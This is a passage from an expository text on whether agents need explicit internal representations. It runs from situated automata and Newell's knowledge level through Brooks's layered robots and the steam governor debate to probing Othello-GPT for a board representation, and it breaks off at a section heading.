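The machine also knows what it knows. In both combinations that contain state 1, it knows that the door is closed. "The machine knows that the door is closed" is therefore true in every world state compatible with state 1, so by the definition the machine knows that too. Likewise, in both combinations that contain state 0, the machine doesn't know that the door is closed, so it knows that it doesn't know. The two-state machine does no reflecting, since these statements only describe which world states are compatible with its own state.

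Finally, knowledge is closed under consequence, for the same reason that belief is in Hintikka's logic. Logicians call a logic of knowledge with all these properties S5. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* that a machine can satisfy S5 without storing any formulas.

Closure was a problem for theories of belief because no agent can work out every consequence of what it believes. In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's theory, the machine does not need to work out or write down these consequences, because a single value carries infinitely many of them at once. The work of updating that value is unrelated to the difficulty of proving things in the language that describes it.

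A machine still needs circuitry to act on a consequence of the information it carries. Suppose one memory cell carries the information that today is a weekday, and another carries the information that if today is a weekday, the airport road is open. Together the two cells carry the information that the road is open, but a motor that should start only when the road is open needs wiring that combines them. A circuit two layers deep can compute any Boolean function of the cells, though in the worst case the number of gates grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

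### Compiling sentences into a circuit

Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling used their definition to build machines they called situated automata. A designer describes the world in logical sentences, and a program called a compiler translates them into a circuit.

Michael Wooldridge's 1994 summary, *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, quotes an example of Kaelbling's for Ruler, the compiler that handled perception. The designer states that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If there is also an input bit that is on exactly when the sun is out, a suitable circuit is:

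`wet(t) = rain(t) or (wet(t − 1) and not sun(t))`

The circuit needs three gates and one memory cell. A wire from the rain input to the "or" gate implements the rule that rain wets the ground, and a loop through the memory cell implements the rule that wet ground stays wet. If the output bit is off, the ground may still be wet from a garden hose, so the circuit does not know whether the ground is wet.

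The compiler finds the wiring by trying to prove what must be true when the machine starts and what must be true at each next moment, given the present inputs and memory contents. It extracts from each proof an expression for setting a memory cell, then combines these expressions into the circuit. The circuit stays correct by induction. Each cell's starting value stands for something the compiler has proved true at the start. If the cells and inputs stand for truths at one moment, the circuit sets each cell to a value that stands for something those truths and the rules of the world imply about the next moment. If the designer stops the compiler early, the circuit carries less information than it might have, but none of it is false.

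Kaelbling and Rosenschein built a second compiler, Gapps, for choosing actions. It relies on a definition of goals in terms of information:

`G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)`

N is the agent's overall goal, called Nirvana. A part of the machine has p as a goal if it carries the information that p would bring about N. In one example, a robot has three ranked aims: not to crash, to get a block into room 3, and not to bother people. It pushes the block until the block gets stuck in a corner, where pushing would mean touching a wall. It then gives up its lowest aim and asks a person to move the block, and resumes pushing once the block is clear. The robot's circuit does this by checking conditions in a fixed order and outputting the action attached to the first one that holds.

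The wet-ground circuit contains a representation but no sentences. Its memory cell is a distinct part that stands for one condition, and other parts of the machine can use it. The general rules exist only as wiring. Someone who accepts Smith's hypothesis that intelligence requires readable sentences can reply that the reasoning took place in the compiler, which does handle sentences. This reply is fair for situated automata but less convincing for trained networks, because training replaces the compiler and uses no sentences about rain or roads.

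No compiler can handle every description in unrestricted logic, so Ruler accepts only simple if-then rules. Rosenschein tested it on a few small problems, such as tracking objects, and warned that a designer could still write descriptions that required far too much computation to compile. Kaelbling's *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents* argues that symbolic representations are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but are sometimes the better choice. Rosenschein's example of a circuit that tracks a lower limit on the age of someone called Fred suggests when they might be. The designer can reserve a cell for Fred's age, but if the designer doesn't know in advance whom the machine will meet, the stored values must also indicate whom they are about, and they begin to resemble sentences.

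### Is this knowledge too cheap?

On Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, a wet stone knows that something has wetted it. A more serious problem is that every object in every state knows the factors of every number, because those factors are the same in every possible world state. Goals raise a similar problem. A contradiction implies anything, so every machine has every impossible condition as a goal. Kaelbling and Rosenschein set such trivial goals aside.

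They wanted a tool for designing machines, so it hardly matters for their purpose what the definition implies about stones. It does matter for a theory of rational agency, and the natural remedy is to require that the agent use the information. A stone does nothing differently because it is wet, but the wet-ground circuit could switch off a sprinkler. Most people would still hesitate to call a sprinkler controller a rational agent, because it can't use the same information to decide whether to cancel a picnic, whereas an agent that stored "the ground is wet" as a sentence might.

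In other ways the definition is too strict. If the bulb in the storeroom can burn out, the door can be open and the light off while the machine is in state 0. The machine in state 0 then no longer knows that the light is on, even when the bulb works, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What a machine knows therefore depends on which situations count as possible. The designer of a situated automaton writes down the assumptions about what is possible. Nobody does this for a trained network, so a researcher can only measure how reliably an activation accompanies some condition in the cases tested.

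Rosenschein and Michal Irani developed a version that replaces certainty with high probability, but probabilities are harder to combine than certainties. One sensor reading may make it very likely that the door is closed, while the same reading together with a strong draught makes it unlikely. Their method therefore requires the designer to state limits on how probable a condition is, given only part of the machine's state.

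Knowledge in this sense also can't be mistaken, whereas theories of belief revision exist because agents are often wrong. A circuit can be wrong relative to its design. If the designer intended the memory cell to mean that the ground is wet, a faulty sensor can turn it on when the ground is dry. A trained network has no list of intended meanings, so attributing false beliefs to it requires another standard of error.

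### Newell's knowledge level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, looked for a standard in what an agent does. Engineers described a computer at several levels, as voltages in circuits, bits in registers or symbols in a program. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) added a level above the program, where an observer describes an agent only by its goals, the actions available to it and what it knows. A single law, the principle of rationality, connects these. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to the agent that makes its behaviour follow from this principle.

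Suppose an observer sees the trained agent leave early for the airport on weekdays but not on Sundays. The observer can attribute to it the goal of catching flights and the knowledge that weekday traffic is slow, and would attribute the same to the logical agent if it behaved the same way. Newell's definition does not require the attributed knowledge to be true, so an agent that sets off down a closed road can "know" that the road is open. The idea is close to interpretationism, the view that believing something consists in behaving in ways that the belief best explains. Attributing knowledge to a stone does not help predict anything, because a stone has no actions to explain.

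Newell denied that any physical structure in an agent is its knowledge. In his chess example, a good player may need to know whether the queen can take a pawn, whether it could do so next move, whether it could if the bishop moved, and so on without limit. No finite list contains all these facts, so an agent has to generate the relevant ones when it needs them. Newell summarized this as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". Two representations can hold the same knowledge but make very different parts of it easy to reach.

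On Newell's account, an agent with a set of sentences knows everything that follows from them. He accepted that this is false of people but defended it as an approximation. It correctly predicts that people can find the bedroom in their own house and that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures, but it fails for someone who has spent only five minutes studying a new set of mathematical axioms. To predict what that person will work out, an observer needs to know how the person reasons.

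Knowing everything an agent knows and wants may not be enough to predict what it does. In a story by Frank Stockton, a princess secretly signals to her lover which of two doors to open. A tiger is behind one door, and her rival, whom he would have to marry, is behind the other. The story ends without revealing which of them is behind the door he chooses. Newell called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because even a full account of what the princess knew would not reveal her decision.

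Newell and Herbert Simon held that any generally intelligent system must work by processing symbols, and Newell expected symbolic programs to explain how agents act on their knowledge. But his definition of knowledge doesn't depend on that hypothesis. He also didn't give logic a special place among representations, since people get knowledge from pictures, models and remembered scenes too. By his definition, a trained network that behaves as though it knows something does know it, whatever its activations are like.

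### Learning to answer questions

An agent may have knowledge without storing sentences, but drawing conclusions seems to need more. In the traditional procedure, the agent first learns a formula that describes its world, or gets one from a programmer, and then derives answers from it. Each stage can be too slow to be practical.

Khardon and Roth (1994), in *Learning to Reason*, proposed treating learning and reasoning as one task. Their agent gains experience of its world and then answers questions about it. It passes if its answers are right, whether or not it could write down a formula describing that world.

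Suppose an agent has complete records of many past mornings, each listing whether every relevant fact was true. Someone asks whether the airport road is open on every weekday without snow. The agent looks for a record that contradicts the claim and answers yes if it finds none. If the claim is false on at least 1% of mornings, the probability that 300 independent records contain no counterexample is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To keep the probability of making any such error across a million questions at about 5%, the agent needs only about 1,700 records, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of questions.

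The agent never has to search all 2ⁿ possible cases. This is consistent with propositional entailment being difficult, because the agent has records that someone working from a formula alone would lack, and it may accept a claim whose exceptions are too rare to have appeared in those records. Valid deduction from a true formula allows no such exceptions.

Khardon and Roth proved two results that go beyond this simple case. They found an algorithm that learns to answer questions about a class of worlds even though no efficient method existed for reasoning from the formulas that describe them. They found another algorithm for a class of worlds whose formulas nobody knew how to learn in the usual sense. So an agent may be able to answer questions about a world that it has no known way of learning to describe.

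Khardon and Roth's guarantees cover only certain kinds of questions, and the agent's experience must come from the world that the questions are about. Some of their methods also assume an oracle, a source that reliably answers specified kinds of queries during learning. In *Learning to Reason with a Restricted View*, Khardon and Roth (1999) later studied agents that see only part of each situation. They found a tradeoff among what such an agent can learn, the strength of the oracle, and the range of questions the agent can answer correctly.

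### Juba's implicit learning

Real records are nearly always incomplete, and an agent can't check a claim against a record that lacks the relevant information. There is also a lot to learn, and *Lecture 18* (Juba and Li, 2015) gives an estimate of ten million to a hundred million pieces of common-sense knowledge. *Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning* (Juba, 2013) proposed that a machine could learn and use knowledge on this scale efficiently if it never wrote out what it had learned.

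Suppose an agent stores one rule: if traffic is slow, the drive takes more than forty minutes. Its records give the day, the hour and the state of the traffic, but not the length of the drive. Someone asks whether the drive takes more than forty minutes on weekdays after seven.

Brendan Juba's method takes each record in turn, fills in the values it contains, and searches for a short proof of the claim from those values and the stored rule. A record of slow traffic at eight on a Tuesday yields a proof, since the stored rule turns slow traffic into a long drive. A Sunday record also yields one, because the claim covers only weekdays and so can't be false on a Sunday. A record of clear roads at eight on a Wednesday yields no proof. The method then calculates the share of records that yielded a proof.

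To answer the question, a traditional agent would first have to learn the rule that traffic is slow after seven on weekdays. Juba's agent never forms that rule, yet does about as well as if it had. Suppose it uses this many records:

`m = ln(2/δ) / (2γ²)`

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two results hold. First, if a share p̂ of the records yields a proof, the claim is true, given the stored rules, in at least a share p̂ − γ of all cases. Second, if some unstated rules would complete a short proof, and the visible values confirm those rules in a share p + γ of cases, then p̂ is at least p. With γ and δ both at 0.05, the agent needs 738 records. If 95% of them yield a proof, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the claim holds at least 90% of the time.

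The guarantees rest on several assumptions, most of them set out in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012). The records must come independently from one fixed distribution, so the guarantees no longer hold if traffic patterns change. The records must also contain enough information to confirm the missing rules; if none of them mentioned traffic, the agent could not confirm any rule about it. The search covers only proofs of a limited kind, and a proof of that kind must stay within the same limits when known values are filled in. The conclusions are also weaker than those of ordinary logic, because they hold in most cases rather than all, under a definition of validity that Leslie Valiant introduced in 2000. For common sense this is arguably an advantage, since nearly every rule about traffic or eggs has exceptions.

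Belle and Juba's *Implicitly learning to reason in first order logic* (2019) extends the approach to some general statements about objects and their relations. Juba's *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2019) applies it to probabilities, so an agent can reason about them without an explicit model of the distribution.

Juba's agent still works with sentences, since the question is a sentence, the proofs consist of formulas, and the agent may have stored rules. It also consults its records to answer each question, while a trained network keeps only its weights. The result shows that an agent can reach the conclusions a general rule supports without storing that rule, but not that any neural network reasons this way.

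### Language models and an explicit model of belief

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, tested whether language models can match a system with explicit beliefs on a task that requires working out what someone else believes. If Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", listeners tend to infer that Paul thinks Julian does. They infer this less strongly if Paul asks whether John *thinks* so, or if they have reason to doubt that Julian dances.

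Dingyi Pan and Benjamin Bergen gave three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same 20 statements and 20 verbs, such as "know", "think" and "discover", that earlier researchers had given to people. Each statement came with a fact that made it more or less likely. The statement about salsa, for example, came with the fact that Julian was Cuban or the fact that he was German. The models rated how certain the speaker was of the statement on a scale from 0 to 1.

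Pan and Bergen's comparison system was a Bayesian model from the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener reasons about why a speaker chose one sentence over the alternatives. The model represents the speaker's degree of belief as a variable. It calculates how likely a speaker with each degree of belief would be to choose the sentence, then combines the result with how likely the statement was beforehand. The model covers only "know" and "think", so they restricted the main comparison to these two verbs.

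They measured how well each system's ratings predicted people's, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower values are better. They then checked whether adding one system's ratings to another's improved the prediction. The last two columns give the improvement as a chi-square statistic.

| System | AIC | Gain from adding the Bayesian model | Gain when added to the Bayesian model |
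|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | 221.6 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 309.3 | 89.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 342.0 | 121.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 380.4 | 159.8 | 0.2 |

The Bayesian model fitted people's ratings best. Adding it to any of the language models improved the fit considerably, but adding a language model to it made no significant difference. Pan and Bergen concluded that explicit representations of belief might be necessary to make such inferences the way people do.

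The results for each verb are less one-sided. For "know", GPT-4's average rating was almost identical to people's, while the Bayesian model's was 0.14 too high. For "think", the Bayesian model was 0.22 too high and the language models were between 0.16 and 0.25 too low. A system can do well in the overall comparison if its ratings rise and fall with people's, even if they are all too high. The wording of the question also mattered. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul *believed* the statement instead of whether he was *certain* of it, none of the language models differed significantly from people on "know", although the Bayesian model still had the best overall fit.

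The Bayesian model also had an advantage unrelated to explicitness. Researchers had built it for this kind of inference and fitted its three free parameters to people's ratings, while the language models had no such tuning. Pan and Bergen assumed that the language models lack explicit representations of belief, without looking inside them. They also note that the Bayesian model describes what a listener computes, not how. Like a description at Newell's knowledge level, it could predict people's answers perfectly even if nothing in their heads corresponded to its variables.

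All three language models are now old, and later work gives a more favourable picture of how language models handle evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared how models' probabilities changed after new evidence with the change that Bayes' theorem requires. Larger models followed the theorem more closely. In 2026, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* reported that reasoning made language models much better at drawing conclusions from evidence and made them accumulate it more like people do, but only modestly improved their choice of what evidence to collect.

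## Acting without an internal model of the world

Situated automata stored no sentences, but their designers still used sentences to work out what each memory cell should stand for. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought designers didn't need these sentences either. In the mid-1980s he began building robots that moved around ordinary rooms without a central model of them. He argued that most intelligent behaviour, in people as well as insects, needs no such model. If he was right, a capable agent may lack not only stored sentences but also a central model of the world.

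### Brooks's layered robots

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system by behaviour. It lists eight levels of competence, starting with avoiding contact with objects, wandering without hitting anything, and exploring. The designer gets one layer working before adding the next on top. Other mobile robots of the time worked in stages. One program turned camera images into a model of the room, another planned a route through the model, and another drove the motors. These robots could do nothing until every stage worked.

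Each layer consists of small devices that have only a few internal states and pass short messages along wires. The bottom layer reads a ring of sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing echoes. It treats every nearby object as pushing the robot away, adds up the pushes and turns the robot in the resulting direction. It stops the robot if something is directly ahead. A robot with only this layer stands still in an empty room and backs away from anyone who approaches.

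The wandering layer picks a new random heading every ten seconds or so. It takes the sum of the pushes from the layer below and adjusts the heading to steer around obstacles. The adjusted heading then suppresses (that is, replaces) the bottom layer's command to turn. The bottom layer keeps running and can still stop the robot.

The exploring layer looks for a distant place the robot might reach and replaces the random headings with one towards it. When a chair or passer-by makes the robot swerve, this layer reads how far the robot has actually moved and corrects the heading.

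The robot's wiring fixes in advance which command takes priority, and its surroundings determine which commands arise. No part of the robot weighs a wish to cross the room against the risk of a collision, though an observer might think it does.

### The world as its own model

Brooks's main complaint about stored models was that the people who wrote them had already decided which features of the world mattered. A researcher might tell a program only that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on a chair. This reduces a great many different objects to two facts and leaves the program little to do except search. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes Brooks's conclusion that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building most of an intelligent system.

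A stored model goes out of date when someone moves the furniture, but a robot that looks again gets the current position, so the world can serve as its own model. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, explains why looking again need not take much computation. In a building where every door has right angles, a robot might recognise doors from just a top right corner and a bottom left corner in the correct alignment, as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a different kind of door. Kirsh describes Brooks's theory as the view that representation can be exchanged for control. A creature that knows where to look and which behaviour to switch on rarely needs a description of its surroundings.

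Brooks accepted some internal representations, although many readers thought he ruled them out altogether, a criticism he called invalid. In a clarification that Jordanous quotes from *Intelligence without Reason* (1991), he allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected explicit representations of goals and the traditional schemes of AI, which he described as a central store of facts about individual objects, tracked over time and recorded independently of how the system learned them. Of the eight levels he listed, the fourth is building a map to plan routes and the sixth is reasoning about the world. Even the exploring layer has to keep some record of how far the robot still has to go.

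The robots had mixed success in practice. Herbert, which Brooks's group built to collect drink cans, was very unreliable, and there is no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Engineers who tried the layered design found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a simple behaviour could require redesigning the entire controller. This problem is serious for people who wire robots by hand but less serious for trained systems, because a training procedure can adjust all the connections together.

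### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used a much simpler machine to argue that cognition might not need representations. The machine was James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the flywheel speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing up and out. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. If the engine runs too slowly, the arms drop and the valve opens.

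Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, measures the steam pressure, calculates a correction, adjusts the valve and starts again. It would need symbols for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has no separate steps, and van Gelder described the motion of its arms with a single equation:

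`d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt`

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is a friction constant. The first term drives the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows them. The engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on θ.

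Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, for several reasons. Standard explanations of the governor contain no mention of representations. Correlation isn't enough for representation, and the angle doesn't correlate properly with the speed anyway, because the arms lag behind. His main reason was that the speed and the angle continuously determine each other, which he thought a "much more subtle and complex" relationship than one thing standing for another.

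Van Gelder's equation makes it possible to check the point about correlation. When the arms are steady, both the left side and the friction term are zero, which leaves:

`cos θ = g / (l n² ω²)`

Each speed then has its own angle. If the arms are half a metre long, they settle at about 44° when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute and at about 69° when it makes 70. Below about 42 turns a minute they hang straight down, so a slow engine and a stopped one give the same angle. While the speed is changing, the arms pass through angles that correspond to other speeds. Van Gelder was therefore right that the correlation is imperfect, but it is still close over the engine's working range.

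Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, argues that the angle of the governor's arms represents the flywheel's speed. The speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that could. Anyone explaining the governor to a beginner would start by pointing this out, whether or not they used the word "representation". On Bechtel's view, the angle's lag behind the speed only makes it briefly inaccurate, and one thing can represent another while also helping to change it.

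### What a state must do to represent something

Bechtel's argument depends on an account of representation with three parts: the thing represented, the state that represents it and a process that uses that state. Usually the state covaries with the thing, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer covaries with the temperature. Covariation is not enough, because a stone's wetness covaries with rain without representing it. Some process must also use the state because of the information it carries. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues studied cells in the frog's retina that fire more when small, blob-like shapes move past. Researchers describe these cells as detecting bugs, rather than just small moving blobs, because the frog responds to their firing in a way that suits catching bugs.

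A representation must also be capable of error. Suppose a hinge rusts and the governor's arms stay down while the engine races, so the valve stays open as though the engine were slow. This is an error because Watt put the arms there to register speed. Bechtel explains such functions by the biological or social selection process that accounts for why the part exists.

The same idea offers a standard of error for a trained network, even though nobody has specified what its internal states mean. Training keeps the changes to the weights that improve performance, so it is plausibly a selection process too. Suppose training made an activation guide the agent's choice of road because the activation rose whenever the traveller was late. If the activation is high on a morning when the traveller is early, it wrongly indicates that the traveller is late.

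Function may matter even more than covariation in determining what a state represents. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, Bechtel imagines a radiation alarm at a site where there is never a leak. Every alarm is false, but each still represents a leak because its function is to signal one. So although covariation is good evidence of what a state represents, a state can represent something without covarying with it.

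By these standards, Brooks's robots contain many representations. Kirsh had already remarked that the messages on their wires covary with edges in an image, and often with real edges in the room. The sum of the pushes in the bottom layer meets all the conditions. It covaries with nearby obstacles, the wandering layer uses it for that reason, and it is wrong if an obstacle returns no echo.

Brooks and van Gelder can concede this without giving up much. Bechtel calls the governor's representations very low-level and suspects that its admirers object mainly to representations that resemble sentences. Van Gelder and Robert Port had accepted that states and parameter settings of a dynamical system can have "representational status". They insisted only that the rules by which the system changes apply to numbers, not to representations as such. A neural network fits this description well, since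 it does the same arithmetic whatever its activations represent.

### What Kirsh thought concepts were for

Kirsh accepted that a creature can do a great deal by looking in the right places, and asked what it could not do without concepts. Having the concept of red includes grasping that apples and paint can both be red, and being able to consider whether something else might be. He did not insist on an internal language, and allowed that a system might combine subjects and properties systematically without containing parts that anyone could identify as symbols. He was arguing against an idea he attributed to Brooks, that perhaps 97% of human activity involves no concepts.

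Doing a jigsaw puzzle suits Brooks's theory well. A good player looks for distinctive corners and tries a piece to see whether it fits. Since a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of another, the player doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh called such activities situation-determined. They require that the surroundings provide enough visible cues and that no move cause irreversible harm later.

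Much of ordinary life requires more than responding to immediate surroundings. People predict what others will do, prepare for dangers they can't yet see, and follow recipes that aren't written from any particular point of view. They work out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs, and they say things that nothing around them prompted. Making tea involves both responding to the surroundings and thinking beyond them. Pouring takes only eyes and hands, but putting out enough cups depends on how many guests are coming, and loading the tray depends on what still has to go on it and on the route to the parlour.

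Kirsh's point about advice is especially relevant to rational agency. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect the friend to be on crutches, and so can recognise them from a distance. The news changes what the listener expects of a person who isn't there. It is hard to see how a robot could take in such news if its wires carry only signals about its present surroundings.

Learning and control raise similar problems. A controller that grasps drink cans when it detects a streak of red and a shiny, circular surface has no basis for deciding how to grasp a coffee cup. A robot that corrects its mistakes by retracing its steps must recognise landmarks from behind. A household robot that opens the refrigerator and responds to whichever need is strongest can handle hunger and thirst, but it can't decide to skip a bad breakfast in return for a voucher for a good lunch.

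These examples identify abilities that the layered robots lacked. The further claim that nothing could have these abilities without concepts is less well supported, because the argument for it is often just that an alternative is hard to imagine. For instance, Kirsh considers a table that matches an object's shape, hardness, smoothness and weight to a grip, but says it would be enormously complex. A network can now learn such a mapping from examples without anyone writing the table. The network may develop something like concepts in the process, which Kirsh's definition allows because it doesn't require symbols.

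### Representation-hungry problems

Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a narrower objection in 1994. They observed that the robots and the governor respond to things that are sending them a usable signal at that moment. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it concerns something absent or abstract. Absent things include tomorrow's coffee, the number three and an accident that might have happened. They used "abstract" in an unusual way, to describe things whose signals are too varied or unruly to guide behaviour directly. The pope's belongings are an example, because a ring, a robe and a staff have no common look that marks them as his.

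The trip to the airport is representation-hungry in both ways. A traveller at a desk at six o'clock can't see the traffic at eight. A delay may also appear as brake lights, a barrier across the road or a message from the airline, which share no visible feature.

Clark and Toribio's main example was about macaques. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female tends to get her support in fights. Others avoid fighting a macaque they have seen grooming her, even long after the grooming. To do this, they seem to need some memory of who groomed whom and some representation of who ranks above whom.

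Facchin points out in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge* that this challenge is empirical. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet explained such behaviour without representations, not that it was impossible without them. They relied on John Haugeland's account, in which a representation stands in for something not reliably present and belongs to a general scheme for doing so. The governor's arms hardly qualify as representations on that account, because the engine is always attached to them. A defender of representations can therefore concede to van Gelder that the governor works without them and still ask how he would explain memory and planning.

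Some philosophers have tried to answer the challenge directly, for example by proposing new kinds of information in the environment. Facchin, who also rejects internal representations, thinks these answers have not convinced the other side. He instead disputes the challenge's assumption that the environment generally doesn't supply the necessary information about absent or abstract things.

His first example is Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 kilometres from Milan's cathedral, on her first visit to the city. She can't see the cathedral and has no mental map of the way there. She takes the airport train, changes to the yellow metro line, counts three stops and comes up the stairs in front of the cathedral. She can get whatever information she needs from signs, maps, her phone or a passer-by. Animals rely on their surroundings too. Several species of wasp use chemicals to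 mark the places they have searched, so they needn't remember them. Close allies among macaques tend to sit near each other, and dominance among monkeys is often plain to see. Robots with no memory storage have solved T-shaped mazes by using their own position relative to the walls as the record of which way to turn.

For abstract things, Facchin uses networks that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echoes separates the two, yet a network without a hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output) classified most echoes correctly. He argues that such a network has no internal representations. He doesn't count its weights because they stay fixed while it runs and no single weight corresponds to any one thing. But the example is weaker than it looks, because in one of Gorman and Sejnowski's sets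 of tests, adding a hidden layer of 12 units raised accuracy on new echoes from about 73% to about 90%.

These examples show that surroundings often supply more than Clark and Toribio suggested, but not that the agent needs no internal states. Benedetta has to keep count of the stops, and she follows the signs to the metro rather than the toilets because she is going to the cathedral. Facchin replies that he doesn't have to explain what happens in her head, since he is only rebutting an argument for representations, not proving that there are none.

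But a narrower version of the argument still holds. Facchin describes its targets as philosophers who hold that no cognitive process involves representations. Against such a general claim, the argument needs only one kind of task for which the surroundings don't supply the information, even an unusual one. Facchin sets aside dreaming as exceptional and holds that recalling an event without any outside prompt would not restore the assumption, but these are the cases that still need an explanation.

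Facchin also argues that his opponents must regard the challenge as already met. They usually hold that ordinary vision deals with abstract things, since a ball casts the same image on the retina as a ball twice as large and twice as far away. They also treat a person's own moving body as absent, because signals from it reach the brain too late to guide fast movements. If so, all movement guided by the senses is representation-hungry, and Clark and Toribio granted that simple robots manage such movement without representations. But they granted this only for particular robots in settings where a signal was good enough to act on, and someone can agree with them while still holding that human vision faces a harder problem.

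### What model-free learning adds

The Q-learning agent described earlier chooses an action by looking up its scores for the present situation and usually taking the action with the highest one, without working through what might happen next. Yet it can avoid a turning that leads to a traffic jam half an hour later, because jams on earlier journeys lowered that turning's score. Kirsh thought a creature could safely do without representing alternative courses of action only where no move had irreversibly bad effects later. Learned scores largely remove this restriction in situations like those the agent has met before, and to that extent the success of model-free learning supports Brooks.

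Each score is still a representation by Bechtel's standards. It tends to rise and fall with the reward that an action eventually brings, the agent uses it for that reason, and it can be wrong, for instance on the day after a road closes. Kirsh's point about advice holds for this agent. If a friend tells it about the closure, the table has no place to store that information, so the agent has to discover the closure by driving there, probably more than once.

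Large networks trained without a separate model of the world strongly support Brooks's advice to designers, since nobody had to give them a list of facts about chairs. But an engineer could trace every wire in one of Brooks's robots and confirm that it had no map of the room, whereas a trained network may contain a map that nobody designed.

Language models leave Clark and Toribio's challenge open for the same reason. They answer representation-hungry questions, about absent people, about numbers and about events that never happened. When the conversation supplies everything the answer requires, Facchin's explanation may be enough. When it doesn't, and the model has no other source, the information must come from the weights. The model might produce its answer by forming and using internal stand-ins for the absent things, or in some other way. To find out which, researchers have to examine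 and change the model's activations.

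## Internal models found in trained networks

Researchers examine activations mainly with probes and change them with interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. For example, to find out whether the trained agent tracks the traveller's lateness, a researcher could record the agent's activations at thousands of moments, label each moment "late" or "on time", and train a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on new moments, the activations carry information about lateness.

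This is weak evidence that lateness affects what the agent does. The agent may encode lateness without using it, or it may never calculate lateness at all. Its inputs include the hour, the traveller's position and the destination. If the activations merely preserve those numbers, a flexible enough probe can learn to calculate lateness from them.

For this reason, researchers often prefer a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations:

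`p = softmax(W x)`

Here x is the list of activations, W holds one set of weights for each possible answer, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, so it can do more computation itself. Researchers may also train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or directly on the input. If the probe does equally well in these cases, its success on the trained network shows nothing about what that network learned.

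An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. The researcher changes the activations until the probe reads "late" on a morning when the traveller is early, then checks whether the agent takes the faster road. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) match probing and intervention to two conditions much like Bechtel's. Probing tests whether a state carries information, and intervention tests whether the system uses it. Like Bechtel, they think a representation must be capable of error, and they describe a way to check for this. When the network makes a mistake, the probe should read the wrong value, and correcting that value in the activations should correct the mistake.

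### The board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello and applied both methods to it. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The disc on a square can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which player holds the square.

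The network, Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Each move was written as one of 60 arbitrary tokens. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

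They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares in the trained network and at least 27% in a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes misread as few as 1.7% in the trained network and more than 25% in the random one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board. The comparison with random weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training might leave the moves in a form from which the board is easier to compute.

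Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the doubt by changing the labels. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each square as "mine" (held by the player about to move), "yours" or empty. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with only 75% for linear probes trained on black, white and empty. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turns and white on white's turns. To recover its colour, a probe would have to reverse its answer on every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The network studied in 2022 therefore already represented the board in a simple form, but the linear probes missed it because they were trained to predict colours.

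### Changing the board inside the network

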